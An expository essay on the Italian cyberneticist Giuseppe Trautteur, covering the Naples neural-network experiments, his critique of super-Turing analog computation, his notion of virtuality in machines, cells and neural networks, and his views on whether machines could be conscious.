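# Giuseppe Trautteur on machine consciousness and the limits of computation

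## Who is Giuseppe Trautteur, and how did he come to ask about conscious machines?

Giuseppe Trautteur (1936–2025) was an Italian physicist who became professor of cybernetics at the University of Naples Federico II and wrote on computation, consciousness and free will. He thought machines might one day become conscious, more probably as a side effect of attempts to simulate human behaviour than by design. He also thought that no viable theory of consciousness existed and that much cognition needs no conscious subject.

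Trautteur (2004), in *Some remarks about consciousness*, set out these views in twenty-three numbered theses with short comments. By consciousness he meant phenomenal consciousness, which is first-person experience, or what it is like to feel or perceive something. He credited the American philosopher Ned Block with making the term common. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, Block includes sensations, feelings, perceptions, thoughts, wants and emotions under it, and points out that hearing a sound as coming from the left is a different experience from hearing it as coming from the right. A robot with two microphones can tell left from right and turn its head accordingly. Whether there is anything it is like for the robot to hear the sound is a separate question, and it was the one that interested Trautteur. He called phenomenal consciousness "plain" consciousness, and suspected that self-consciousness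 and the other supposedly higher kinds were either the same thing or much easier to explain.

### The Naples group

Cybernetics, the field Trautteur started in, is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded it in the 1940s. Eduardo Caianiello, the theoretical physicist who brought it to Naples, defined it as the study of complex dynamic systems of any kind that work by exchanging information among their parts. His examples were brains, social organisms and logical networks. Tamburrini quotes this definition in *Dal Gruppo di Cibernetica dell'Istituto di Fisica Teorica al Corso di Laurea*, a history of the group. Under this definition, brains and machines do not differ in principle, so a cyberneticist who asks how brains come to be conscious will soon ask the same about machines.

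The group formed in 1958 at the Institute of Theoretical Physics, which Caianiello directed, and Wiener lectured there that autumn. Trautteur co-wrote the group's report on its research for the academic year 1961–62, so he had joined by then.

Much of the work started from a model of neural networks that Caianiello published in 1961. An artificial neuron is a switch with a threshold. It multiplies each signal arriving from other neurons by the strength (the "weight") of the connection, adds up the results, and fires if the total is high enough. Caianiello's model has two equations. The "neuronic" equation describes how every neuron changes state, and it treats the weights as constants because neurons change state so fast. The "mnemonic" equation describes how the weights change slowly, according to the history of joint activity of the neurons they connect. The assumption that the two speeds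 are far apart is called the adiabatic hypothesis. Trautteur was still thinking partly in these terms in 2004, when he divided the life of an organism by time scale into evolution, learning and current behaviour, and placed consciousness in current behaviour, the fastest of the three.

Educanda ("convent schoolgirl") dealt with the fast half of the model. The group built its roughly 100 artificial neurons from valves and electromechanical relays. Potentiometers, which are adjustable resistors, connected the neurons, and their settings determined the network's architecture. The experimenters chose an external input and a pattern of resistances, let the network run, and studied the cycles of activity it fell into, which they called *riverberi* (reverberations).

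A network of a hundred on–off neurons has a finite number of joint states, 2<sup>100</sup>. If each state determines the next, the network must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. Finding out how long these cycles are and what they depend on requires building the network or simulating it. The university did not yet own a computer adequate for the project, so the group obtained time on IBM machines at the Italsider steelworks in Bagnoli.

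Gambardella and Trautteur (1966), in *Experimental observations on a small active network*, reported experiments of this kind. They connected threshold elements at random, tried various patterns of connection and checked some predictions of earlier theories. The probabilistic approach, which predicts a network's activity from averages, worked within its limits of validity. A small amount of random refractoriness, in which elements cannot fire again for a while after firing, made the network much more stable. But they found no general relationship between structure and operation, except that the activity of the whole network depended strongly on small variations in the single element and in the wiring. This was discouraging for anyone who hoped to work out what a network does from a diagram of its connections, although an exploratory study of one small network cannot show how large ones behave.

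In the slow half of Caianiello's model, the weights change as the network runs, but a potentiometer stays where the experimenter has set it. So Trautteur and Giuseppe Gambardella, with V.A. Rapisarda of the University of Catania and the engineer Mario Saffiotti, used silver to make artificial synapses, the junctions between neurons. These were electrochemical resistors with variable resistance, which the three physicists described in print in 1965. The device was meant to imitate the learning rule that the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949: a connection grows stronger when the neuron on one side of it repeatedly helps to fire the neuron on the other. Such a device stores what it has learned as a physical quantity, with no symbol standing for it. Decades later, Trautteur returned to the question of whether such analog hardware can do anything that a symbol-processing machine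 cannot.

### From networks to logic

The group broke up around 1970. In 1968 its laboratory became a separate institute of the National Research Council at Arco Felice, a few kilometres away, and Valentino Braitenberg, who had led the work on nervous systems, left for Tübingen. Caianiello moved to Salerno in 1972. Trautteur stayed on in the old institute's cybernetics section with Francesco Lauria and a handful of younger colleagues.

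Cybernetics was fading. Termini, who had joined the Naples laboratory as a young physicist in the late 1960s, gives one reason in *All'ombra di nuove scienze in fiore* (2023): established disciplines could claim the field's results as soon as they appeared. Stephen Kleene's theorem on what a neural network can do, for instance, is now treated as a theorem about formal languages. Tamburrini reports another explanation, that the field never had a theory of information adequate to living systems.

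Trautteur, who had taught the course on information theory, came to hold a more radical version of this complaint. He thought that engineers use "information" for a logarithmic quantity over probabilities, computer scientists for data structures and molecular biologists for combinatorial schemes, and that none of these is what the word ordinarily means. He argued that any general definition is circular unless one posits a conscious subject who understands the message. Philosophers who explain meaning by causal or statistical links between a signal and its source would reject this. If he was right, though, a science of information exchange could hardly postpone the study of consciousness. He kept the old name of the field and signed the 2004 paper as full professor of cybernetics, when few people still used the title. After his death, Lieto (2025), in *Morte di un cibernetico napoletano*,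 called him the last great cyberneticist of the school that Caianiello founded.

After the group broke up, Trautteur worked mostly on computability theory. Its central object is the Turing machine, an idealised device that computes by changing symbols step by step according to a finite table of rules. This work was closer to Educanda than it looks, because a finite network of on–off neurons is a machine with finitely many states, and adding an unlimited tape to write on makes such a machine a Turing machine. Caianiello had devoted a summer school at Ravello to these connections in 1964.

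The dblp bibliography lists two papers by Giuseppe Trautteur from 1975. One, with Salvatore Di Gregorio, is on reversibility in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same local rule. A grid is reversible if it can always be run backwards. The other, with Giovanni Criscuolo and Eliana Minicozzi, is on limiting recursion, in which a machine may revise its answer any finite number of times. This allows a machine to handle the problem of telling whether a given program ever halts, which no Turing machine can solve in the ordinary sense. The machine answers "no", starts running the program, and switches to "yes" if the program stops. Its last answer is always correct, but if the program never stops, running it never shows that the "no" is final.

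He also taught functional programming, in which a program is an expression to evaluate. In Lisp, the best-known functional language, a program has the same form as the data it works on, so one program can read another and run it. His later notion of virtuality generalises this to the ability of one physical machine to behave as another by interpreting the other's code.

Richard Weyhrauch, an American artificial intelligence researcher, was a visiting professor in Naples in 1980–81. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur worked with him on proofs that use reflection principles. A reflection principle lets one infer A from the statement "theory T proves A". A program that has to establish A can either construct a proof inside T, or reason about T from outside to show that a proof of A must exist, and then assert A by reflection. The second method is often much shorter.

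However, the logician Martin Löb proved that a consistent theory containing ordinary arithmetic can prove "if A is provable, then A" only for those A that it already proves. The general principle has to come from a second theory that describes the first, so the Naples work dealt with whole families of interacting theories.

By the early 1980s Trautteur had worked with systems that reason about their own reasoning, and he knew that they could be specified exactly and programmed. This seems to have shaped his view of what self-reference can explain. In the 2004 remarks he classed self-reference as introspection, a system's analysis of its own parts or processes, which he considered well understood and already present in operating systems. He kept the word reflexion, with an x, for the complete folding of a process on itself that we experience as our own identity. Valitutti and Trautteur (2017),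 in *Providing Self-Aware Systems with Reflexivity*, tried to approximate reflexion in a modified Lisp interpreter.

### The Italian *Gödel, Escher, Bach*

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published in the United States in 1979, Douglas Hofstadter tries to explain how a self can arise from self-reference. He starts with formal systems, which are sets of meaningless symbols and rules for manipulating them. The symbols acquire meaning when their pattern matches a pattern somewhere else. Kurt Gödel used such a match in 1931. He assigned a number to each formula of arithmetic, so that statements about numbers were also statements about formulas, and then constructed a formula that is true exactly if it has no proof in the system. Hofstadter calls such a structure a strange loop, in which moving up through the levels of a system leads back to the start.

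Hofstadter moves from formal systems to minds by analogy. A single neuron means as little as a single symbol in a formal system, but higher-level patterns of firing stand for things in the world, and some stand for the very system they occur in. On Hofstadter's account, the "I" is a loop of this kind. This account doesn't depend on the neurons being alive, and the library catalogue summary of Hofstadter (1999), *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, concludes that if consciousness can emerge from a formal system of firing neurons, computers will attain human intelligence.

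Adelphi, a Milan publisher with a literary reputation, brought out the Italian edition of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (Hofstadter, 1984) in October 1984. According to a Turin antiquarian bookseller's description, Trautteur edited the book and translated it with Barbara Veit, Giuseppe Longo, Settimo Termini and Bruno Garofalo. Termini, a physicist, had joined the Naples laboratory in the 1960s, so the translation was partly a product of Neapolitan cybernetics.

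The evidence of how Italian readers received the book is mainly its printings. The bookseller's copy belongs to a second printing of December 1984, two months after the first, and dealers also offer a copy dated 1990 and a 2005 reprint in another Adelphi series. The quick second printing suggests that demand exceeded the publisher's expectations, though not by how much. Tirassa and Cevolani (2025), in *Giuseppe Trautteur (1936-2025)*, the death notice that circulated among Italian cognitive scientists, credit his editorial work with introducing generations of scholars to fundamental texts on minds and computing. The notice lists no titles, and death notices are generous, but Hofstadter's book is an obvious candidate.

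Although Trautteur edited the book, he took less from it than one might expect. In 2004 he cites Hofstadter's observation that machines which interpret other machines form a "tangled" hierarchy of levels, and he accepts it. But he does not accept that self-reference yields a subject. He writes that no consciousness "(nor self-cs) is involved" in the introspective kind of self-reference.

### The Venice workshop

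From 1989 to 1993 the National Research Council ran a national robotics programme, to which the Naples cybernetics section contributed work on high-level control and communication for robots. Under this programme Trautteur organised a Workshop on Consciousness at the Cini Foundation in Venice in June 1991. Computer scientists, roboticists, neurophysiologists and psychologists discussed the prospects for designing automata capable of introspection, reflection and other salient properties of human consciousness. This is an engineer's framing, since it assumes that one could list the properties and ask whether a designer might build in each one.

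Bibliopolis published the contributions in Naples as *Consciousness: distinction and reflection* (Trautteur, 1995). The contributors had little in common beyond the topic. The American psychologist Julian Jaynes had argued that humans acquired consciousness through culture only some three thousand years ago. Weyhrauch came from logic and artificial intelligence, and Luc Steels, a Belgian, from robotics. George Reeke and Gerald Edelman were neuroscientists who explained the brain through a kind of natural selection among groups of neurons, and Edelman was sceptical of the idea that the brain is a computer. Cristiano Castelfranchi worked on the cognitive science of goals and social action, and Lamberto Maffei and Lucia Galli-Resta on the physiology of vision. Salvatore Guccione, from Trautteur's section, wrote three pages on the notion of levels. Trautteur returned to this notion in 2004, warning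 that talk of "levels" explains nothing unless one specifies what makes something a level.

Consciousness was only one of Trautteur's research subjects afterwards. The University of Naples Federico II's publication page *Trautteur, Giuseppe* lists work between 1999 and 2007 on analog computation, "algorithmic structures for consciousness", how people keep their balance when standing, and an agent-based model of the Battle of Trafalgar.

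The closest thing to a sequel to Venice is a joint paper by Cordeschi, Tamburrini and Trautteur (1999), *The notion of loop in the study of consciousness*. Nearly every treatment of consciousness they knew relied on loops, except perhaps quantum-mechanical theories. Cordeschi and colleagues sort these loops into those that express the control of an organism's dealings with its environment and those that express self-reference. The first class belongs to cybernetics and the second to logic, and Trautteur had by then spent years on both fields. The paper also sets a recent model by the psychologist Jeffrey Gray beside an early cybernetic design for a self-observing system by Donald MacKay, who had taught on a course in Naples in 1962. The three found no conclusive evidence on whether consciousness needs loops, but they thought loops were as good a candidate as anyone then had for an essential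 ingredient of subjectivity.

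## What did he think computers can and cannot do?

In the 1990s several logicians and computer scientists argued that some machines could compute functions that no Turing machine can. They called this hypercomputation or super-Turing computation, and analog devices were favourite candidates. An analog computer uses physical quantities to represent those in a problem, as a voltage might represent a speed, and most people take these physical quantities to vary continuously. A continuous scale has more points than there are programs. Programs are finite texts, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can contain every real number. Most real numbers therefore have a sequence of digits that no program can print. If a voltage could have one of these values, a device that read it digit by digit would do something that no Turing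 machine can.

Trautteur called this idea a snare, although he had helped to make analog synapses in the 1960s.

### Measuring an uncomputable number

In the abstract of *Beyond the SuperTuring snare*, Trautteur (2005) traced the conceptual difficulties of building an analog super-Turing source to "epistemic problems" with physical measurement, meaning problems about what a measurement lets us know. The following example is not Trautteur's, but it shows the kind of difficulty involved.

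If all programs are numbered, one can define a number *r* between 0 and 1 whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if program *n* eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. No Turing machine can print all the digits of *r*. A paper on observers in physics, *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020), gives the standard proof. If a machine called Halts could always determine whether a given machine stops on a given input, one could build another machine, Catch22, that takes a machine's code and uses Halts to determine whether that machine stops when given its own code. If it does, Catch22 loops forever; otherwise, Catch22 stops. Given its own code, Catch22 would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so Halts cannot exist. Since an input can be written into a program, the result also holds for programs that take no input.

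Suppose a metal rod is exactly *r* metres long. To read digit 100 of *r*, somebody must measure the rod to within about 2<sup>-100</sup> of a metre, which is some two million billion times smaller than a proton. The atoms at the end of the rod move by far more than that, so the rod doesn't have a length this exact. Each further digit halves the permitted error.

Even with perfect instruments, no finite set of readings could show that the source is uncomputable, because any finite run of digits is also the beginning of a computable number, such as the one that continues with zeros forever. Running program *n* can confirm that its digit is 1 but, as in limiting recursion, never that it is 0, and a Turing machine could do that without the rod. Mathematicians can prove that some programs run forever, but no general method does this for all programs that do. If nature contained such a rod, we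 could not recognise it by measuring it, and we could not cut one to length without already knowing the digits.

### The case for hypercomputation

Copeland and Sylvan defend the other side in *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine*. They point out that Turing's 1936 thesis concerned what a human clerk can do by rote with paper and pencil, and that it implies nothing about the limits of machines in general. They regard those limits as an open empirical question and think that, for all anyone knows, the brain may exceed Turing's limits. They also hold that what is computable always depends on which basic operations are available, and that Turing's choice of operations has no special status.

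One of Copeland and Sylvan's examples is a Turing machine coupled to its environment. The machine receives the digits of an uncomputable number one at a time through an input channel, doubles each one and writes down the result. No isolated Turing machine could produce that sequence. Another example is the accumulator machine, which stores real numbers as amounts of an idealised "charge" and adds them by letting the charges collect. It can multiply any real number by three, including numbers that a Turing machine cannot produce. They concede that a Turing machine can match its output exactly for computable inputs and approximate it as closely as one likes for the rest.

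In both examples the uncomputable part comes from outside. Copeland and Sylvan answer the charge that such machines are unreal by saying that Turing machines are imaginary too, since no real machine has an endless tape or parts that never wear out. This is true, but the accumulator depends more on its idealisation. A Turing machine that halts has used only a finite stretch of tape, so a big enough real machine could do the same job. An accumulator with even a tiny fixed error can do only what a Turing machine can. Still, Trautteur's objection is about what we could know, and it doesn't prove that nature contains no uncomputable quantities. A defender could hope for a well-tested physical theory that predicts one.

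Later work took into account the resources that measurement uses. *An analogue-digital church-turing thesis* (Beggs, Costa and colleagues, 2014) attaches a physical experiment to a Turing machine, which consults it as an oracle, a source of answers that the machine can't compute itself. In one experiment, an unknown mass *a* between 0 and 1 sits on the right pan of a balance, and a block stops that pan from sinking. The machine chooses a test mass *z* for the left pan. If *z* is greater than *a*, the left pan sinks and triggers a signal. Otherwise nothing happens. The machine estimates *a* more and more closely by trying different masses.

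The closer the two masses are to being equal, the more slowly the pan sinks. The time it takes is √((*z* + *a*)/(*z* − *a*)), so if *a* is about one half, detecting a difference of 2<sup>-*n*</sup> takes about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> units of time. For *n* = 100 that is 2<sup>50</sup> units, or about 36 million years if the unit is a second.

If a machine's running time may grow only as a polynomial in the length of its input, the number of digits it can read therefore grows only as the logarithm of that length. For an input of a million symbols, this is about twenty digits times some constant. Beggs and colleagues propose the complexity class BPP//log* as an upper limit on what such systems can do. Roughly, this class contains the problems that a randomised machine can solve in polynomial time, with a small chance of error, if it also receives a helping string of logarithmic length that depends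 only on the size of the input.

The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann had proposed a larger class, P/poly, for neural networks with real-valued weights, in which the helping string may grow polynomially. Her class is larger because her networks take only a constant amount of time to measure each further digit of a weight. Beggs and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that a neuron's response consists of straight segments instead of a smooth curve. They also note that about eleven neurons measure the one weight that isn't rational, which is the source of all the network's super-Turing power, while a thousand or so others do ordinary computation.

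Even BPP//log* contains problems that no Turing machine can solve, since the helping string may itself be uncomputable. So the bound reduces the possible gain from measurement but doesn't eliminate it. Beggs and colleagues accept that matter consists of atoms and that real measurements have limited precision. They reply that computer science ignores such limits too, because a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise only the simplest class of patterns, which would leave complexity theory with nothing to study. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but Trautteur objected to attempts to build super-Turing machines, and the mathematics doesn't answer that objection. *The Power of Analogue-digital Machines*, which uses the same kind of model, restricts its results to ideal devices with ideal measurement, although it mentions an electronic engineering project to build super-Turing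 machines.

*Analog Computation and Representation* (Maley, 2020) argues that analog computing does not require continuity. Some analog computers of the last century contained circuits that responded abruptly. Engineers needed them to model gears, for example, because gears have some slack and one wheel turns a little before the next one moves. Maley holds that a computer is analog if it represents numbers by quantities such as voltage or rotation. If this is right, analog computing does not need infinite precision either, and the super-Turing debate was about a property that an analog computer may lack.

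### Running another machine's code

Trautteur wanted to compare analog and digital computers by what they do, without relying on impossible measurements. So he asked whether any analog computer can interpret program code. This is what a universal machine does. If M is any Turing machine and *x* is its input, a universal machine U satisfies

U(code of M, *x*) = M(*x*).

U receives a description of M along with M's input, and gives the output that M would have given.

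For example, suppose a machine T reads codes made of two letters, D for "double" and A for "add one", and obeys them from left to right. Then T(D, 5) = 10 and T(A, 5) = 6. T's wiring never changes, but it behaves as a doubling machine or as a machine that adds one, depending on its code. It can also stand in for machines that nobody has built, such as one that doubles and then adds one, T(DA, 5) = 11, or one that adds one and then doubles, T(AD, 5) = 12.

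T is not universal, because its two letters describe only a few machines. But U accepts the code of any Turing machine, and some Turing machines are interpreters themselves. Let V be an interpreter with a different notation, in which 0 means "double" and 1 means "add one". Then

U(code of V, (01, 5)) = V(01, 5) = 11.

Only U exists as hardware. U behaves as V, and V behaves as a machine that doubles and then adds one. One could add more interpreters on top, but each would increase the running time, because one step of a virtual machine usually takes several steps of the machine below it.

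In the 2004 remarks Trautteur wrote that what mattered to him about this theorem was virtuality, the fact that such codes exist at all, rather than universality. Even T has a little virtuality. Hofstadter's tangled hierarchy of interpreters also gave him a respectable meaning for the word "level". At the bottom there has to be a physical machine (his example was a Pentium processor), and he thought this machine was what grounded the symbols. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had used "grounding" differently, for the connection between symbols and what the senses pick up.

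Trautteur insisted that virtuality is not simulation. A simulation resembles its object *secundum quid*, in a certain respect, while virtuality tends towards "equality without residue; full substitutivity". A program that predicts the motion of a pendulum is a simulation, because it gets the positions right but doesn't produce a swinging pendulum. A program that interprets the code of an old pocket calculator is an example of virtuality, because it produces real sums and can replace the calculator.

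One could object that there is some residue here too, because the virtual calculator runs at a different speed, uses a different amount of power and has no keys to wear out. It replaces the original as a computing machine, which is enough if computing is all we wanted from it. That is easy to accept for a calculator but much harder for a brain. Trautteur considered it a "huge open metaphysical problem" to say what kind of thing a running program is, as distinct from the activity of a physical machine.

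### Virtuality in analog computers

The classic analog computers did not take programs as input. Maley describes an electronic one that computes how a mass on a spring moves when a force *y* acts on it, using the equation *x*″ + 3*x*′ + 16*x* = *y*, where *x* is the position of the mass, 3 the friction and 16 the stiffness of the spring. The computer consists of an adder, an inverter, two integrators and two potentiometers that set the coefficients. The operator turns a potentiometer to study another spring, and connects the parts differently to solve another kind of equation. The "program" is therefore the wiring and the settings, which no part of the machine reads as code.

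But an engineer could replace each potentiometer with a circuit that multiplies two voltages (this example, again, is not Trautteur's). The numbers 3 and 16 could then be entered as voltages, and one unchanged circuit could behave as any of the machines for equations of this form. The pair (3, 16) would be the code for one of them. This is virtuality within a narrow class of machines, and it doesn't require infinite precision.

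Trautteur and Tamburrini returned to the problem in "A note on discreteness and virtuality in analog computing", which dblp lists under 2007. Discreteness matters to virtuality because an interpreter has to tell one code from another. If noise can shift a voltage by 0.02, the interpreter can't reliably tell 3.00 from 3.01, and only a finite number of codes are usable. If one analog interpreter ran on another, the errors could accumulate from level to level. Digital machines prevent this by rounding every signal to the nearest symbol. An analog machine that interpreted long programs would probably need to do something similar, and might then no longer be fully analog.

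### Virtuality in cells

In *Does the cell compute?*, Trautteur (2007) turned to computation in biology. In *Computational virtuality in biological systems*, Garzillo and Trautteur (2009) answered that the cell does compute. According to their abstract, virtuality is a key feature distinguishing genuinely computational systems from others, and there is evidence that the cell's basic machinery has it. If so, when molecular biologists talk about computation in the cell, they are using more than a metaphor.

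Garzillo and Trautteur mention no experiment in the abstract, so the argument seems to reinterpret known biology. They also don't name a mechanism, but protein synthesis is the obvious candidate. A ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, reads a strand of RNA three letters at a time and adds the amino acid that each triplet stands for. The same ribosome can make very different proteins from different strands. For example, bacteria don't naturally make insulin, but they do when they receive the human insulin gene.

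However, a ribosome builds a protein, which then does its own work, whereas an interpreter itself does the work of the machine whose description it reads. The comparison fits better if the whole cell is the interpreter, since a cell with a new gene behaves as a different cell would. Even then, it's unclear whether a cell can run a second interpreter on top of the first, as U runs V.

The criterion is also open to dispute. It seems to exclude an adding machine that can only add and most of the analog computers that Maley describes, though people have long called both computers. Horsman, Kendon and Stepney agree that it has been difficult to show that computation in biology is more than an analogy, but they start from a different theory, about how physical systems relate to abstract concepts, so a cell might meet one criterion and not the other.

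### Virtuality in neural networks

Garzillo and Trautteur offered only an agenda for the nervous system. They wanted theoretical results and simulations on recurrent networks, in which signals can travel in loops, to guide neuroscientists in looking for virtual computing in the brain. Trautteur was already working on this with Roberto Prevete and Francesco Donnarumma, whose doctoral thesis he supervised. The page *Donnarumma, Francesco* in IRIS, the Naples repository, lists their 2007 paper, "Virtuality in neural dynamical systems".

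They started from a puzzle about speed. Some brain areas perform more than one task, and they switch between tasks faster than learning could change the connections. In terms of Caianiello's old model, the behaviour changes at the speed of the neurons while the weights stay where they are. Donnarumma (2009), in *A Model for Programmability and Virtuality in Dynamical Neural Networks*, proposed a network with permanently fixed weights whose behaviour depends on auxiliary inputs. It is a continuous-time recurrent network, in which the activity of each neuron changes smoothly according to a differential equation. A common form of the equation is

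τ<sub>*i*</sub> d*y*<sub>*i*</sub>/d*t* = −*y*<sub>*i*</sub> + σ(Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*ij*</sub>*y*<sub>*j*</sub> + *x*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the activity of neuron *i*, τ<sub>*i*</sub> sets how slowly it reacts, *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the weight of the connection from neuron *j*, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is input from outside, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the activity within limits.

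Donnarumma, Prevete and Trautteur (2012), in *Programming in the brain*, explain the construction as "pulling out" the multiplication *w*<sub>*ij*</sub>*y*<sub>*j*</sub>. Normally this happens at the synapse, where the weight is a physical property. In their network, a small fixed subnetwork does the multiplication and receives the weight as a signal. If a neuron has activity 0.5 and the programming input is 0.8, the subnetwork passes on about 0.4. If the programming input drops to 0.2, it passes on about 0.1, and no synapse has changed. When the fixed network receives the code for all the weights of a network in the chosen class, it behaves as that network would. In Educanda, the experimenters had to adjust potentiometers to get this effect.

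In Donnarumma's experiments, the fixed network reproduced the dynamics of the networks whose weights it received as code, and it tolerated variations in the time scales of its inputs and outputs. In the 2012 tests, the construction was also robust to various sources of noise. This is probably the most solid result to come out of Trautteur's question. It shows that a system of continuously varying quantities can interpret codes for a class of other such systems when precision is limited.

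If every connection needs its own multiplying subnetwork, interpreting a fully connected network of 100 neurons takes 10,000 subnetworks, so the interpreter is much bigger than the networks it interprets. If the class has a size limit, the interpreter can't interpret itself, whereas a universal Turing machine can.

*A modular architecture for transparent computation* (2016) recounts that Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag had already proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, and that 886 units are enough for a universal one. But their proof relies on packing strings of symbols into single numbers. To hold 100 binary symbols, a neuron's activity must have at least 2<sup>100</sup> distinguishable values, which brings back the problem of the metal rod. The Naples network can do less than theirs, but it still works when there is noise.

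*A continuous time dynamical Turing machine* (Postlethwaite, Ashwin and Egbert, 2024) describes a way to embed any specified Turing machine in a continuous-time recurrent network. That includes a universal machine, so in principle the answer to Trautteur's question is yes. The answer may be trivial, though, because a continuous system that imitates a Turing machine could be digital in the same sense as an ordinary computer. The voltages in a digital computer also vary continuously, but engineers arrange its parts so that only two ranges of voltage matter. In the Naples construction, by contrast, the programming inputs represent weights as quantities, so the code itself remains analog.

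This does not show that brains work this way. A programmable brain would be expected to switch quickly, but an ordinary network with fixed weights can also settle into different patterns of activity when its input changes. To tell the two apart, neuroscientists would have to find signals in one area that work as a code for the connections of another. In 2015, Donnarumma, Prevete and colleagues, without Trautteur, suggested where to look. In *A Programmer-Interpreter Neural Network Architecture for Prefrontal Cognitive Control*, they cast the prefrontal cortex as the programmer and the motor and premotor areas as interpreters. Their model could perform the 1-2-AX task, a standard test in which the correct response to a letter depends on the letter before it and on whether the last digit shown was a 1 or a 2. They also found that the scheme could be repeated at several levels of a hierarchy,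 much as one interpreter can run on another.

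## Did he think a computing machine could be conscious?

Trautteur thought a machine could become conscious, by design or more probably by accident, though he couldn't say how. In the 2004 remarks, he called this "entirely possible" but named no machine or date. He also dismissed the view that most or all things are conscious as useless for understanding the human case.

If a machine can become conscious by accident, its builder might wrong it without knowing it is conscious. Trautteur's five-page book chapter *Etica ed emozioni nei sistemi artificiali* (2007) is about ethics and emotions in artificial systems.

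He could name no mechanism because, as he put it, "There simply are no viable theories of consciousness." He thought the problem went beyond a shortage of evidence, because scientific theories explain facts that anybody can check, but only the person who has an experience has access to it. Researchers therefore disagree even about what counts as a fact of consciousness. He valued the few objective results, such as measured delays in perception and the disorders of consciousness that the neurologist Antonio Damasio had described, and suspected they came from the only legitimate studies so far.

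In the same journal issue, the neuroscientist Christof Koch takes a more confident view. He says in an interview with Lavazza (2004), *La coscienza è localizzata e possiamo scoprire dove*, that consciousness has a location in the brain and that we can find it. Trautteur and Koch could both be right, since knowing which neurons are active when someone sees red doesn't tell us why their activity feels like anything.

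Lacking a theory of consciousness is a weak basis for saying that machines might be conscious. The neuroscientist Romain Brette calls it a fallacy to argue that, because we don't know what consciousness requires, we can't rule it out in a particular artefact. Even without that knowledge, we know that certain things can't be conscious in anything like the usual sense. This objection applies less to Trautteur than to most, because he spoke only of what some artefact might become. He also assumed that consciousness probably depends on physical systems that are essentially classical, large-scale and deterministic. If so, no known law of physics restricts it to brains, which leaves conscious machines possible but doesn't make them likely.

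### Cognition without a subject

Trautteur's assumption of classical physics conflicted with quantum theories of consciousness. The neurophysiologist John Eccles had proposed that chance quantum events at the junctions between neurons allow for free will. Others appealed to quantum correlations across large biological molecules. Trautteur called the whole subject "spooky" and knew of no large-scale quantum state with a definite connection to consciousness.

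Trautteur also dismissed the hope that complexity alone would produce consciousness, though he expected any conscious system to be very large and intricate. He compared that hope to shaking a test tube of some alchemist's brew and waiting for a homunculus. This is a good reply to anyone who appeals to size alone, but it doesn't answer someone who names a particular kind of organisation and explains why that kind should matter.

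His own argument started from the signals that organisms exchange when they communicate. Whatever else the signals carry, he wrote, is "in the eye of the beholder". Information technology is therefore really "data structure technology", and we supply the meaning when we treat a machine as if it had beliefs and purposes. He concluded that a great deal of thinking needs no meaning, not that machines can't think.

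His best example was logic. In 1929 Kurt Gödel proved the completeness theorem, which says that in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", every conclusion that follows from a set of premises can be proved by fixed formal rules. The rules refer only to the shapes of the symbols, so a machine can get from "p or q" and "not p" to "q" without knowing what p and q stand for. Trautteur suggested that this theorem might be the first great result of artificial intelligence, decades before the field had a name, because it completely explained correct deduction, which is undoubtedly a mental activity.

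The word "completely" is too strong. The theorem guarantees that a proof exists whenever a conclusion follows, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can always tell whether it does follow. The theorem also doesn't explain how people choose which conclusions are worth drawing. Still, it establishes what Trautteur needed, that correct reasoning can proceed without anyone understanding it. He took the same view of planning, games, memory and pattern recognition. He was even willing to ascribe attention to a robot, in the sense of selecting one task among many and performing it correctly.

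### Translation as a test

Trautteur thought that cognition without a subject might have a limit. Early artificial intelligence had left the great problems of common-sense reasoning, machine translation and speech recognition unsolved. He wrote that these problems "perhaps" marked the dividing line between cognition as rationality and true understanding.

Machines can now do much of what lay beyond that line. Telephones routinely transcribe speech. The organisers of WMT (2025), the annual machine translation conference, describe general translation between widely used languages as nearly human in quality, although they consider specialised texts in science, finance and law far from solved. In the conference's 2024 evaluations, annotators marked errors in human translations as well as in machine output. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, found that no human translation came first in any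 of the three language pairs. Human translations came second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese, eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, and sixth and ninth of 19 for English to German, which had two human versions. In the two previous years, humans had come first in five of six pairs.

Leading systems still fail in odd ways. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, collected 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that these systems translate badly. One is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated it into Czech using *sestra*, the word for a female nurse. Avoiding the mistake takes only the common sense that people who hold a men's record are men. But the benchmark includes only examples that at least eight of ten machine translations get wrong, so it shows little about how the systems handle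 ordinary text.

Trautteur distinguished performing a cognitive task from understanding what is going on, and under that distinction no translation score can prove that a machine understands. Translation errors don't prove that it lacks understanding either, since a tired human translator could also make the mistake of translating the nurses as women. So translation can't serve as the watershed he was looking for.

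He could have accepted machine translation by extending his thesis and saying that translation needs no conscious subject either. But translation seemed to consist of handling meaning, and he held that there is no meaning without a conscious subject. If a machine without a subject can translate, then meaning in his sense explains less of what people do than he supposed. He also could not have used machine translation to show that today's systems lack consciousness, because programs that imitate human language are the kind of artefact in which he expected consciousness to arise by accident.

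### Why self-reference was not enough

Many theories of consciousness rely on some form of self-reference. Trautteur classed self-reference by a program as mere introspection. Introspection becomes difficult when a system analyses the parts doing the analysis. For example, a program that measures free memory uses some memory to do so. Trautteur compared such difficulties to well-understood results on undecidability and incompleteness, and saw no need for a conscious subject to deal with them.

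He used this against higher-order thought theories, which connect consciousness with thoughts about thoughts. On such a theory, I see a red light consciously if I also think that I am seeing it. Trautteur replied that if thoughts are just operations on symbols, then machines already have thoughts about thoughts and should be conscious. He noted that some authors, such as the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, tentatively accept this if the machine's symbols are connected to the world in the right way. Others, such as Damasio, reject it because the machine is not alive.

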